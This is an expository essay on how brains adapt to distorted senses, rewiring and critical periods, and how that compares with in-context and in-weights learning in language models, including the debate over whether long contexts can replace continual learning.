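### Prisms and upside-down worlds

A common prism lens shifts everything a person sees sideways by ten degrees, without changing how their arm responds. People point too far to that side at first, correct themselves with practice, and then miss in the other direction after they take the prisms off. *Improvement of Navigation and Representation in Virtual Reality after Prism Adaptation* describes treatment sessions in which patients who neglect one side of space make at least 200 pointing movements over 15 to 20 minutes.

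People looking through prisms correct for part of the optical shift before any practice, because they can detect it from their surroundings. In experiments with 44 people, *How to Get the Full Prism Effect* found that the first error matched the full optical shift only when participants sat in darkness and had been slightly rotated by the researchers.

Inverting the view is far more drastic. The American psychologist George Stratton wore inverting lenses in the 1890s, and researchers at Innsbruck later ran many longer experiments. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) recounts the history of the Innsbruck work. For the first three days, participants reached in the wrong direction and stepped over lamps that hung from the ceiling. By the fifth day, objects could appear upright when people traced them with their hands. According to this account, vision was permanently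 upright and behaviour perfectly correct from the sixth day. One of the researchers, Ivo Kohler, wore such goggles for 124 days.

The claim that people who wear inverting lenses come to see the world upright is doubtful. In the 1990s, four men wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they walked without a stick, and they later rode bicycles, but none of them said that the world had turned upright. At the end, copying a model made of building bricks still took them twice as long as normal. They also judged whether shaded shapes bulged out or curved in, which depends on where the light seems to come from. Three of the four continued to answer as if the picture were inverted, and brain scans showed no reversal in the map of the visual field in early visual cortex.

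In both accounts, people learn to act well within about a week, and their actions improve before their perception does. The accounts differ on whether perception ever catches up. The shading test is stronger evidence on this than a verbal report, because people who have grown used to inverted images may just start to describe them as normal.

### Rules that conflict with habit

A mirror reversal can be harder to learn than a shift or a rotation, because the usual way of correcting an error makes the error worse. Suppose a cursor on a screen moves right whenever the hand moves left. A person aims straight ahead but drifts ten degrees left, and the cursor goes ten degrees right. Out of habit, the person corrects by moving the hand another ten degrees left, which sends the cursor twenty degrees right.

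Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, compared a mirror reversal with a 90-degree rotation, with ten people in each group. Participants had to follow a target that moved unpredictably, at up to about two cycles per second, which left little time to work out each movement deliberately. Both groups improved in a single session. The rotation group learned to correct for 72.5 of the 90 degrees and showed an aftereffect of 32.4 degrees when the rotation was removed. The mirror group showed no significant aftereffect, which suggests they had not adjusted their existing skill.

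Yang and colleagues conclude that the mirror group had begun to build a new controller, meaning a separate link between what they saw and how they moved. They cite evidence that unconscious adaptation to a rotation usually stops at 15 to 25 degrees, no matter how large the rotation is, so a large change requires another kind of learning.

The main alternative explanation is that people use a deliberate strategy. *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* describes mirror reversal as a task that people learn mostly this way. Each explanation may be right for different tasks, because a person has time to think "go the other way" when reaching for a stationary target but not when chasing a fast one.

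Finding the rule can also take much less time than using it well. In *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning*, people working on a tablet compensated fully for a mirror reversal within 90 trials, but their movements remained imprecise. In an online version with over 600 people, some learned the reversal after a single trial, and they were the ones who had moved the cursor around to find out what it did. A mirror reversal is an example of what the first section calls changed behaviour, and exploration reveals the new rule much faster than small corrections can.

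### Replacing one sense with another

People can also use one sense to get information that another normally provides, which is called sensory substitution. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a dental chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points in its back, driven by a television camera. Blind people who could move the camera themselves learned to recognise objects from the vibrations.

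Braille is an older form of sensory substitution. Makin and Krakauer (2023) note in *Against cortical reorganisation* that many blind people can read it at 7.5 characters per second, from dots about 2.3 millimetres apart. Some blind people find their way around obstacles by listening to echoes.

Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and many neuroscientists have taken this to mean that the area has switched to touch. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled people's errors in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the area has switched. The pulses disrupted reading more there than over the brain area that handles touch in the reading hand, although that area should still do most of the touch processing. Such pulses also spread to other regions, and they disrupt blind people's processing of word meanings too. Much of the visual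 cortex may receive some input from touch and hearing in everyone, and blindness could strengthen that input.

Touch and hearing can also improve in sighted people who wear a blindfold. According to *Short-term visual deprivation reduces interference effects of task-irrelevant facial expressions*, these gains disappear within about one to three hours of seeing again, or within a day after longer blindfolding. Changes that reverse so quickly probably come from existing neural connections rather than new ones.

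### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The most radical experiments rerouted signals from one sense to a brain area that normally handles another. In newborn ferrets, surgeons damaged a normal target of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut the auditory fibres that lead to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

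*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* found that the rewired auditory cortex contained groups of neurons that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex normally does. Input had therefore changed how the area developed. But *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* points out that the cells in the rewired part of the thalamus kept their normal arrangement, so input did not determine everything.

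von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals still identified lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on that side, but largely lost this ability when the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed as well. Auditory cortex was therefore doing something visual.

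Makin and Krakauer accept this result but think people overinterpret it. The animals only had to detect a light, not tell one line from another, so the test didn't show that the new groups of neurons were useful for seeing shapes. Visual and auditory cortex also have similar basic circuits, and both may perform much the same operations on whatever input they receive. Nobody knows whether the experiment would work in a region with a different structure, such as prefrontal cortex.

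### Critical periods and inborn structure

The surgeons operated on newborn ferrets because young brains are more easily reshaped. During a critical period, experience has an unusually strong effect on how circuits develop, partly because the mechanisms that later limit plasticity are still immature.

In classic experiments, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. When they reopened it, the kittens saw very poorly through that eye, and nearly all the neurons recorded in their visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The same treatment had far less effect in adult cats. *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* reports that even one week of wearing special goggles greatly expanded the areas of a month-old kitten's cortex that responded to vertical lines.

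Early plasticity has limits too. Makin and Krakauer argue that most neurons in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens would normally have received signals from both eyes, so closing one eye strengthened connections that already existed. Most children who have a stroke around birth have lifelong disabilities, even though the brain is most plastic at that age. Language is a partial exception because it can shift from the left side of the brain to the right, but the matching areas on the right already help with language in healthy people.

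Makin and Krakauer say that cortex never takes on a truly new function, at any age. Other researchers have proposed instead that human cortical areas can take on a wide range of unrelated functions at birth. The ferret experiments fall between these two views, because the rewired cortex processed a new kind of signal but may have used operations it already had.

Adults can learn very narrow skills. In *Adaptation, perceptual learning, and plasticity of brain functions*, people practised a visual task for five hours with one eye covered. When they switched eyes, they did no better than people with no training, and perhaps slightly worse. Practice had apparently changed an early stage of vision, before the signals from the two eyes combine, so only the trained eye benefited.

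Brains learn quickly in some settings partly because they have evolved inborn structure. According to Makin and Krakauer, the map of the body in the cortex is largely in place at birth, even though a fetus can experience little in the womb. Inborn structure helps when the environment shares the regularities of the environments in which it evolved. Someone in inverting goggles still moves among solid objects in three-dimensional space, and someone holding a robot arm still has the same joints and muscles. These experiments each changed one relationship in an otherwise ordinary world, so they can't show how well a brain would adapt if objects did not last or space had no familiar form.

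## Where do learning in brains and in language models correspond, and where do they part?

A brain learns at several speeds at once, and a language model has at least two, because it can adapt through its context or through weight updates. Researchers often compare in-context adaptation to working memory, since both hold information in temporary activity, and weight updates to lasting changes in synapses. This mapping predicts some of what is easy for people and networks to learn, but it explains less well how they store what they learn.

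### Rules, habits and the order of lessons

The order of examples affects how well people learn categories. When a simple rule separates two categories, people do better if they see all the examples of one before any of the other (blocking). When no simple rule separates them, people do better with the examples mixed together (interleaving). Psychologists have often explained this with two separate learning systems. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) asked in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* whether a single network could produce both effects.

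Their task had 64 items, which we can think of as lines with eight possible lengths and angles. In the rule-based version, only one feature mattered. For example, short lines might belong to category A and long ones to category B. In the other version, the boundary between the categories ran diagonally, so both features mattered. A small transformer learned from 32 items and then had to classify the other 32.

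A transformer that could learn only through weight updates did better with interleaving in both versions of the task, because under blocking, training on category B overwrote what it had learned about A. The researchers then trained a transformer on 12,000 similar tasks until it could learn a new rule from its context. When it could learn from context and through weight updates at the same time, it showed the human pattern, in which blocking helped with the simple rule and interleaving helped with the diagonal boundary.

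Learning in context and learning in weights interact because errors drive weight updates. When in-context learning succeeds, the model already predicts the right answer, so its weights hardly change and little of its earlier learning is overwritten.

In a second task, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. They saw nine of the 25 combinations and had to infer the rest. In the original human study, 47 of 58 people succeeded with blocked examples and 36 of 60 with interleaved ones. With weight updates alone, a transformer learned the nine combinations but failed on the new ones. After similar preparation, it inferred nearly all the new ones from blocked examples in its context.

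The prepared network did better with blocked examples because every task in its preparation had a simple rule and blocked examples. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had no such preparation, but they also did better with blocked examples on the grid. Russin and colleagues suspect that ordinary text encourages this, because writers tend to put related points next to each other.

The network also showed a trade-off between flexibility and retention. To imitate an overloaded working memory, the researchers randomly cut off the network's attention to examples in the context. The network then learned more slowly and made more errors, but it remembered more once the context was gone. People who learn with a heavier load on working memory also take longer and retain more. Fast-slow training had a similar side effect: when the helpful instructions used in training were removed, the weights trained alongside them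 did worse than weights from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The same task for people and transformers

Russin and colleagues compared their networks with earlier human studies, whereas Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave people and transformers versions of the same task. Their experiments included 530 people in total. Each person saw an image in the middle of a ring of seven other images and seven digits. One image in the ring matched the middle one, and the right answer was the digit three steps clockwise from that matching image. Nobody told participants the rule, but they got feedback after each answer, so they could work out the rule or memorise which digit went with each image.

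The researchers varied how often images repeated. The kth most common image appeared with a probability proportional to

1 / k^α.

With α = 0, all 150 training trials used different images. With α = 4, one image took up 139 trials and two others shared the remaining 11. Afterwards, a test with new images checked whether people had learned the rule, and a test with familiar images that had no match in the ring checked whether they had memorised the digits. Random guessing would score 10%.

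| Learner | Training | New images (rule) | Familiar images (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | All different (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People | Highly repetitive (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers | All different (α = 0) | Nearly 100% | Chance |
| Transformers | Highly repetitive (α = 4) | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers both switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1, and very few learned both. When half the trials came from varied images and half from repetitive ones, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both.

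People and transformers also found the answers in similar ways. In one experiment, people had to move a small clear window over a blurred screen. Those who had learned the rule looked for the matching image first, then moved three steps on. The transformers had formed an induction head, described in the second section. One attention head linked each digit to its image, and the other found the matching image. The main difference was that the transformers linked all seven pairs at once, while people looked up only the one they needed.

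Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied images first and repetitive ones later were better at the rule than people who saw them in the opposite order, and just as good at the memory test. Transformers gained from neither order, because whichever strategy they learned second replaced the first. Order can still matter within a context, as it did for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but learning in context doesn't overwrite any weights.

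The study has two limits as a test of the mapping. The transformers started from random weights and trained on 640,000 sequences, so they resembled people in what they learned but not in how quickly they learned it. The memory test also doesn't show where people stored the answers. Someone who saw only three images in training could have kept three digits in working memory. The researchers call this "in-weights" learning in both people and networks, but they did not measure synapses.

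### Does a context forget as people do?

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in their title, *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*. They tested four open language models on sequences that moved at random among four or eight states, with fixed probabilities for each move. The models saw 500 steps of a target sequence, either in one run or in five blocks separated by other sequences. The models then saw up to several hundred steps of yet another sequence before they had to predict the target again.

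People usually remember better when they space out their practice. Spacing also helped the models, and gaps of 100 to 400 steps worked best. On the eight-state task, Llama 3 8B still scored 0.79 after 600 distracting steps, on a scale where 0 is no better than treating all states as equally likely and 1 is perfect. Small networks that learned the same sequences through weight updates scored between 0.45 and 0.54.

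Kang and colleagues did not test people, however. They fitted a standard model of human memory to each system's results and compared three of the fitted parameters with values from earlier human studies. They measured the difference as a squared distance that accounts for how much the human values vary, so a typical set of human values would score about 3. The closest language model scored 273. Llama 3, which remembered best, scored 500, further from the human values than any of the networks trained through weight updates. The study therefore found a spacing effect in language models but not human-like memory.

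Forgetting in a context also has a different cause. The earlier examples remain word for word unless the harness has removed them, so a model "forgets" when it fails to use them. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, a theoretical analysis of simplified transformers, shows that attention mixes information from different tasks in the same prompt, which sometimes helps and sometimes causes errors. In Kang and colleagues' tests, labelling each sequence as the target or a distraction improved the models' scores, presumably because it helped them find the right examples. A context also doesn't fade with time, so a harness can save a session and resume it from exactly the same point a year later.

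### A learning algorithm that runs in activity

Working memory holds information, but in-context learning also uses that information to change behaviour. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposes that activity in the prefrontal cortex and connected areas can do both, because slow changes in synapses can produce a second, faster way of learning. In this theory, dopamine signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, and gradually adjusts synapses in these areas. After many related tasks, activity alone can track choices and rewards and adjust behaviour.

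They demonstrated this with a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself. In each game, the network repeatedly chose between two options with new payout probabilities, such as 25% and 75%. After the network had trained on many games, they fixed its weights. In further games it still tried both options and settled on the better one, about as efficiently as algorithms designed for the purpose. If the two probabilities had always added up to 100% in training, it found the better option sooner, because a failure of one option was evidence for the other.

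This is in-context learning in a model of the brain, because θ stays fixed while behaviour changes with the record of past events. But the network has to compress that record into a fixed amount of activity, whereas a transformer keeps separate keys and values for every token in its context.

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in mice. The mice licked one of two spouts for water, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials. Throughout 30 training sessions, the researchers used light to block a common form of synaptic strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, in five mice. These mice learned to follow recent rewards more slowly than five control mice. The same block had no detectable effect in five other mice that were already experts at the task. But when the researchers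 briefly silenced the region in expert mice, past rewards had little influence on the next choice.

The expert mice are the closest biological counterpart to a model with frozen weights. They had learned to adapt from trial to trial through synaptic change, and afterwards neural activity was enough for them to keep adapting. But the block affected only one form of plasticity in one brain region, so other synapses could still change.

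*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from four rats to show what such learning might change. The rats searched for rewards in a maze with three areas. Rewards became less likely while a rat stayed in one area and recovered when it moved to another. Early on, the rats' prefrontal activity shifted in opposite directions after a reward and after a failure. Later it shifted towards leaving in both cases, and it reset when the rat entered a new area, before the rat knew whether it would find a reward there. The rats had learned a new way to learn from outcomes, although the recordings can't show which synapses had changed.

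### Where the two part

**Synapses change during use.** A person's synapses have changed slightly by the second round of the lamp game, while a released model's weights stay the same. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* (2024), an earlier version of Russin and colleagues' paper, assumes that people update both working memory and synapses more or less continuously. A person experiences events in a single order, which affects both kinds of learning, whereas a network can receive examples in one order within its context and in another across its training steps.

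**People choose much of their own data.** A child decides where to look and what to pick up, and the people who learned the mirror reversal after one trial were those who had explored with the cursor. Developers choose the text for a language model's pretraining. A model has more control during reinforcement learning or when it works as an agent, because its actions determine what it sees next. But a deployed agent's choices change only its context and notes, while a person's choices also affect how their synapses later change.

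**Synapses have less information to work with.** Training programs calculate each weight's contribution to the error by working backwards through the network, a method called backpropagation. Consider a chain of two weights with the output

ŷ = w₂w₁x.

If the error is e = y − ŷ, backpropagation changes the first weight by

Δw₁ = η × e × w₂ × x.

The right change to w₁ depends on w₂, which belongs to a different connection. If the output is too low, w₁x has to rise when w₂ is positive and fall when w₂ is negative. The three-factor rules in the previous section don't use w₂, so they have to find the right direction by trial and error, which is slow in a large network. Some researchers think brains approximate backpropagation, while Hattori and colleagues call it nonbiological. Their mice and artificial networks still developed similar ways of adapting, so different rules can lead to similar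 abilities.

**Brains consolidate memories by themselves.** Language models have no built-in process like the hippocampal replay described in the previous section for consolidating their context when a session ends. The harness may save notes, or a developer may later train on the session's record, but both depend on a system that people built around the model.

**Developers can copy a model, but nobody can duplicate or rewind a person's synapses.** A company can start a million sessions from the same snapshot. This helps researchers, who can give a model hundreds of first attempts at a new game, while a person gets only one. But the copies don't automatically share what they learn.

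### Is a language model like a person with amnesia?

Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting memories of new events, usually after damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas. People with it can follow a conversation and keep many older memories, but may soon forget that the conversation took place. Language models have a similar limitation. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models lack continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

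A language model with frozen weights resembles a patient with amnesia in that each new session starts from the same point as the last, and written notes can help. But the model lacks more than the patient does. Henry Molaison, who lost most of the hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953, could still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Synapses in other parts of his brain were still changing. A model with frozen weights can't build up a skill this way, however often it repeats a task in separate sessions.

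Within a session, a model can keep a long record of a game in its context and use rules it discovered hundreds of moves earlier, whereas Molaison could lose track of new information as soon as something distracted him. The comparison with amnesia therefore understates what a model can learn in one session. It also overstates what the model retains between sessions. Notes can restore facts and plans, but researchers dispute whether they could ever replace practised skill. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that they could not.

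The amnesia comparison also suggests the wrong remedy. A person who recovered would remember their own life again, but if every session updated one set of weights, the model would combine the experience of millions of unrelated conversations.

### Does pretraining correspond to childhood or to evolution?

In 2018, Wang and colleagues contrasted AI systems that needed thousands of hours of play to master a video game with people, who can usually grasp the basics of a new one in minutes. This is a difference in sample efficiency, or how much a learner achieves with a given amount of experience. Whether the difference still exists depends on when we start counting each learner's experience.

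Whether Russin and colleagues' network is efficient by this measure depends on whether we count its preparation. It learned a new category rule from 32 examples, but only after going 20 times through 12,000 tasks with 32 examples each, or 384,000 examples. The researchers compare this preparation to the development that people go through before they take part in a psychology experiment. The Oxford comparison of 640,000 sequences with 150 trials leaves out what the people had learned before the experiment, since they were adults, while the transformers started with random weights.

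If pretraining corresponds to childhood, language models learn much less efficiently than children. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield mention BabyLM, a competition to train language models on fewer than 100 million words, roughly the number a child hears by early adolescence. Large models commonly train on trillions of words, and 10 trillion is 100,000 times as many as the child hears. This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because children also learn from years of seeing, touching and acting, and large models learn more facts than any child does.

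Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a language model starts training from random weights. Karpathy therefore resists close comparisons between the two, and calls models "ghosts" rather than animals because evolution did not train them. According to thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel pointed out that everything evolution passes on has to fit into 3 gigabytes of DNA, and concluded that evolution is closer to finding a learning algorithm than to pretraining.

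The figure of 3 gigabytes allows one byte for each of the genome's roughly three billion letters. Because there are only four possible letters, two bits each would be enough, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The genome is too small to store encyclopedic knowledge, but it can specify cell types, wiring patterns and rules for changing synapses. Pretraining gives a model both facts and the ability to learn from context, so it corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood learning.

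The verdict changes with the comparison we choose:

| Pretraining corresponds to | What the person has used | What the model has used | Which needs less experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | About 100 million words by adolescence, plus other experience | Trillions of words | The person, by a wide margin in words |
| Evolution | A childhood, plus the new task | The new task only | The model |
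| Both, with all earlier learning counted | Evolution, a childhood and the new task | Pretraining, later training and the new task | Unclear, because there is no common unit |
| Both, with all earlier learning left out | The new task only | The new task only | The best models, on ARC-AGI-3 |

The last row is the most useful for predicting how quickly a trained model and an adult will learn something new. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, so people no longer have a general advantage in learning new games. But this comparison doesn't account for any similar games in Astra's training data. It also provides little evidence about learning in an environment for which neither evolution nor pretraining has prepared the learner.

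The second row is the hardest to defend. Evolution did not teach people English or the rules of chess, but pretraining teaches a model both, so treating pretraining purely as evolution fails to count them as things the model had to learn.

### The energy bill

The same question arises with energy. In February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question (quoted in Tom's Hardware). He argued that training a person takes 20 years of life and food. According to Fortune (2026), he also wanted to count the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

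ARC Prize estimated how much energy its human testers' brains used while playing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or about 0.067 cents for each of the nine games in a typical session. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game.

The price of running Astra covers much more than electricity, so these figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with what ARC Prize paid its testers, which was about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they completed. By that measure, Astra cost roughly 19 times as much as a person who finished the game.

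At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, which would cost $700 at the same price. The whole body uses roughly five times as much. Training a large model takes far more energy, but the trained model can serve many people. Suppose training takes 35 million kilowatt-hours, or 10,000 times what the brain uses in those 20 years. With 10,000 users, the training energy per user equals what one brain uses in that time, and with 10 million users it is a thousandth of that. Whether the model uses less energy overall then depends on how much it takes to run.

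If we include human evolution, the energy total for people is much larger. At 3,500 kilowatt-hours each, the brains of 100 billion people would have used 350 trillion kilowatt-hours. But we would have to count that energy for language models too, because they learn from text that people wrote and so depend on human evolution.

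## Could a long enough context replace learning in the weights?

A language model's context could in principle hold years of experience. If a model could learn everything it needed from such a context, it would hardly matter that its weights don't change during use. Dario Amodei thinks this may turn out to be nearly true. Steven Byrnes thinks that no context, however long, can replace years of weight updates. The publication Transformer quotes Dwarkesh Patel calling the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for general intelligence, and reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed.

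### Byrnes's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Continual learning gives a learner new concepts, and the learner can keep building further concepts on top of them.
2. A network with fixed weights can represent only what its forward passes can compute.
3. Imitating a learner's results is different from running its learning algorithm.
4. Therefore a context cannot stand in for years of learning.

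Byrnes's examples of continual learning are the human brain, AlphaZero (which mastered board games by playing against itself), and deep Q-networks (which learned Atari games by reinforcement learning). Each can go from beginner to expert and discover things nobody has demonstrated, as people did when they invented mathematics and science. Byrnes thinks discussions of language models often miss this and treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information. Longer contexts and better notes help with that problem, but he argues that no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what they would gain from 20 years of work in a field.

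The second premise is that context affects a model only through its activations, and the weights determine what those activations can do. For instance, the one-layer attention model described earlier will never fit a curve, however many examples it gets. A large model can fit vastly more, but Byrnes expects a wholly new science to lie far outside its range.

To explain the third premise, he imagines a deep Q-network that learns the Atari game Breakout over a million updates. A transformer trains on the record of the Q-network's play, and its weights are then frozen. The transformer may imitate the Q-network well at a given level of skill. But to imitate the Q-network's learning, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what a million updates do to the Q-network's weights.

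An ideal imitator could do this. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every possible program, would eventually find the program that trains the Q-network and run it, but no real computer can carry it out. Training a transformer finds only the best imitation that its forward passes can produce.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks that a language model can imitate an ordinary person, Joe, both before and after he spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but that it cannot imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field absent from the training data.

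He says the conclusion doesn't imply that language models are unintelligent or that they could never lead to superintelligence. He also doesn't apply it to a system that keeps training its own weights, because the training code would then do the learning.

### The textbook and the sealed data centre

Byrnes offers two thought experiments. In the first, someone gives a model, in its context, a giant textbook of a new science wildly different from anything in its training data. Byrnes says the model could "absolutely not" understand, criticise and build on the science without weight updates.

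The second borrows Amodei's phrase for powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Suppose we sealed such a country off in a virtual environment for the equivalent of a century. If its inhabitants were human geniuses, we would expect them to have developed new sciences and schools of philosophy by the end. Byrnes doubts that language models with fixed weights would develop any. He allows that future models might match what the human geniuses could do in a minute, since activations can imitate a small number of learning steps.

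The data centre is a harder test than the textbook because the models in it would have to invent the new concepts and choose which problems to work on. A model given a textbook only has to absorb and use the concepts it contains.

Nobody has run either experiment, and Byrnes presents his answers as opinions. The closest evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Models used a grid much better when the prompt described it than when they had to infer it from a walk. This suggests that a textbook would help a great deal, although the models were already familiar with the concept of a grid.

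### How much of learning requires new concepts?

In a conversation with Patel in early 2026, Amodei described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He thought that this ability, together with the broad skills from pretraining and reinforcement learning, "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, but added that he didn't know for sure and that there might be gaps. Anthropic is also working on continual learning within a single model, and he thought there was a good chance it would be solved within a year or two.

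His main example was programming, where a new employee might take six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that few people complained that the model lacked a year's experience at the company.

This challenges Byrnes's first premise, or at least its importance. An experienced programmer who joins a company rarely needs new concepts. They need to learn where things are, why earlier decisions were made and what their colleagues prefer. If most learning on the job is like this, a model that already has the concepts could get the rest from its context.

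Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. His video editors learn his and his audience's tastes over many months, and nobody writes down most of what they learn. A longer context helps only if it contains that experience in some form.

The form in which experience is recorded also determines how long the context has to be. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, while ten billion cover eight months. At that rate, 20 years of screenshots would take about 300 billion tokens. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might cover several months. If a person takes in 40,000 tokens of text a day, 20 years of text would take about 290 million tokens, which is 290 times the largest window that Anthropic offers.

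Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer texts, because a model may do worse at lengths it hasn't trained on, and they need enough memory to store the keys and values for every token. The problem is still large, because the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the context's length. A context 290 times as long requires about 84,000 times as much computation for attention.

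Byrnes would make the same objection to an infinite context, so none of this answers him directly. He also doesn't claim that people need new concepts for every job. He and Amodei disagree most about work that does require new concepts, such as founding a new field, and Amodei's country of geniuses would presumably have to do some of that.

### Can a system learn if its network doesn't?

A language model is usually part of a larger system in which it can write out its reasoning, save notes and run programs. That system can change even if the model's weights do not. Similarly, a computer's processor is fixed, but it can run any program that fits in memory. On this view, Byrnes's second premise may be true of the network, but we can infer little from it about what the system can learn.

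*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on this approach, predicts that better notes will make continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. It says older models often brought up irrelevant notes. Kimi K2.5 still mentions an irrelevant note about an apple, which Claude ignores. Notes can also outlast the model that wrote them, since a new release can read, correct and condense them. The weights then improve through ordinary training, while the lessons of a particular job pass from one version to the next as text.

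Byrnes replies that replacing one forward pass with 10,000, along with written reasoning, changes nothing in his argument. This is too strong in principle, because a person who can only do arithmetic could, with enough paper, carry out every step of training a neural network, and so could a model with enough room to write. His argument is stronger in practice. If a model updated a million-weight network in writing, using one token per weight, a million updates would take a trillion tokens, enough to fill a million of today's largest context windows.

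A model could avoid this by writing a training program and running it, which would take seconds to start. But the system would then be learning by changing weights, even if they belong to a different network. That supports Byrnes's view of how the learning happens, but it also shows that a frozen model can start it. *Doc-to-LoRA*, which turns a document into an adapter, also changes the weights, but Byrnes doesn't count it as the kind of continual learning he means.

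In a simpler objection, one critic asked Byrnes whether a system that filled its database with the usable knowledge of 1,000 unwritten textbooks would still not count as learning. Byrnes distinguished storing information from understanding it. A database can store a sentence about a new concept, but the model still has to interpret that sentence with the same weights as before.

Some evidence supports him. In Lampinen and colleagues' codebook experiments, models given the right document could rarely use it unless their training had included examples of how to do so. The critic still has a point, because if anything a frozen system does counts as handling information, no result could show that it understands. The dispute is meaningful only if understanding affects performance, for example by allowing a system to find errors in its 1,000 textbooks and write the next one.

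### Would Bayesian inference get there?

Another reply to Byrnes is that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, which can in principle learn anything. A model with a long enough context might therefore be able to learn anything too. Byrnes answers that Bayesian inference is limited by its set of hypotheses, and that the true account of a new science would be far outside the model's set.

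The range of tasks in a model's training and the range of functions its weights can compute from a context are different limits. Goddard and colleagues' transformers solved linear tasks outside their training range, so the first limit is not strict. Their weights could evidently compute the right answers for those tasks. Byrnes's argument depends on the second limit.

Nobody knows how far the second limit extends in a leading model, and it may be gradual. The same critic suggested that as hypotheses get further from what a model knows, they might take more evidence to reach, and more of them might be missing altogether. In that case, a longer context would help less and less after a while, and both sides could be right about different sciences.

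Byrnes points out that no context window could turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into GPT-5. Amodei could accept this, because his position requires only that weights can become good enough for context to supply the rest. Byrnes would deny that any fixed set of weights could be good enough for context to supply a century of discoveries.

### Imitating a learner as it learns

Algorithm distillation is the most direct challenge to Byrnes's third premise. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), by Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind, trained transformers on records of other systems learning by trial and error, from their clumsy early attempts to their skilled later ones. The transformers learned to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Because the actions get better over the course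 of a record, a transformer has to predict that improvement to predict the whole record well.

One of the games takes place in a dark room of nine by nine squares. The player knows its own position but can't see the goal, and has 20 steps in each attempt. Given a new goal, the frozen transformer explored at first, then went to the goal more and more directly over successive attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play didn't improve in this way. The context had to cover several attempts, since otherwise it contained no improvement for the transformer to continue. The transformer improved faster than the algorithm that had produced the records.

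So a frozen network can imitate the process of learning as well as its results. But this doesn't show that the network runs the original reinforcement learning algorithm, and Byrnes hesitates to conclude that it does. The room has only 81 squares, so a network that has learned to search until it finds a reward and then return to the same square will improve steadily, without any general method for learning games. The network also improved faster than the original algorithm, which fits this explanation, since an exact copy would have improved at the same pace.

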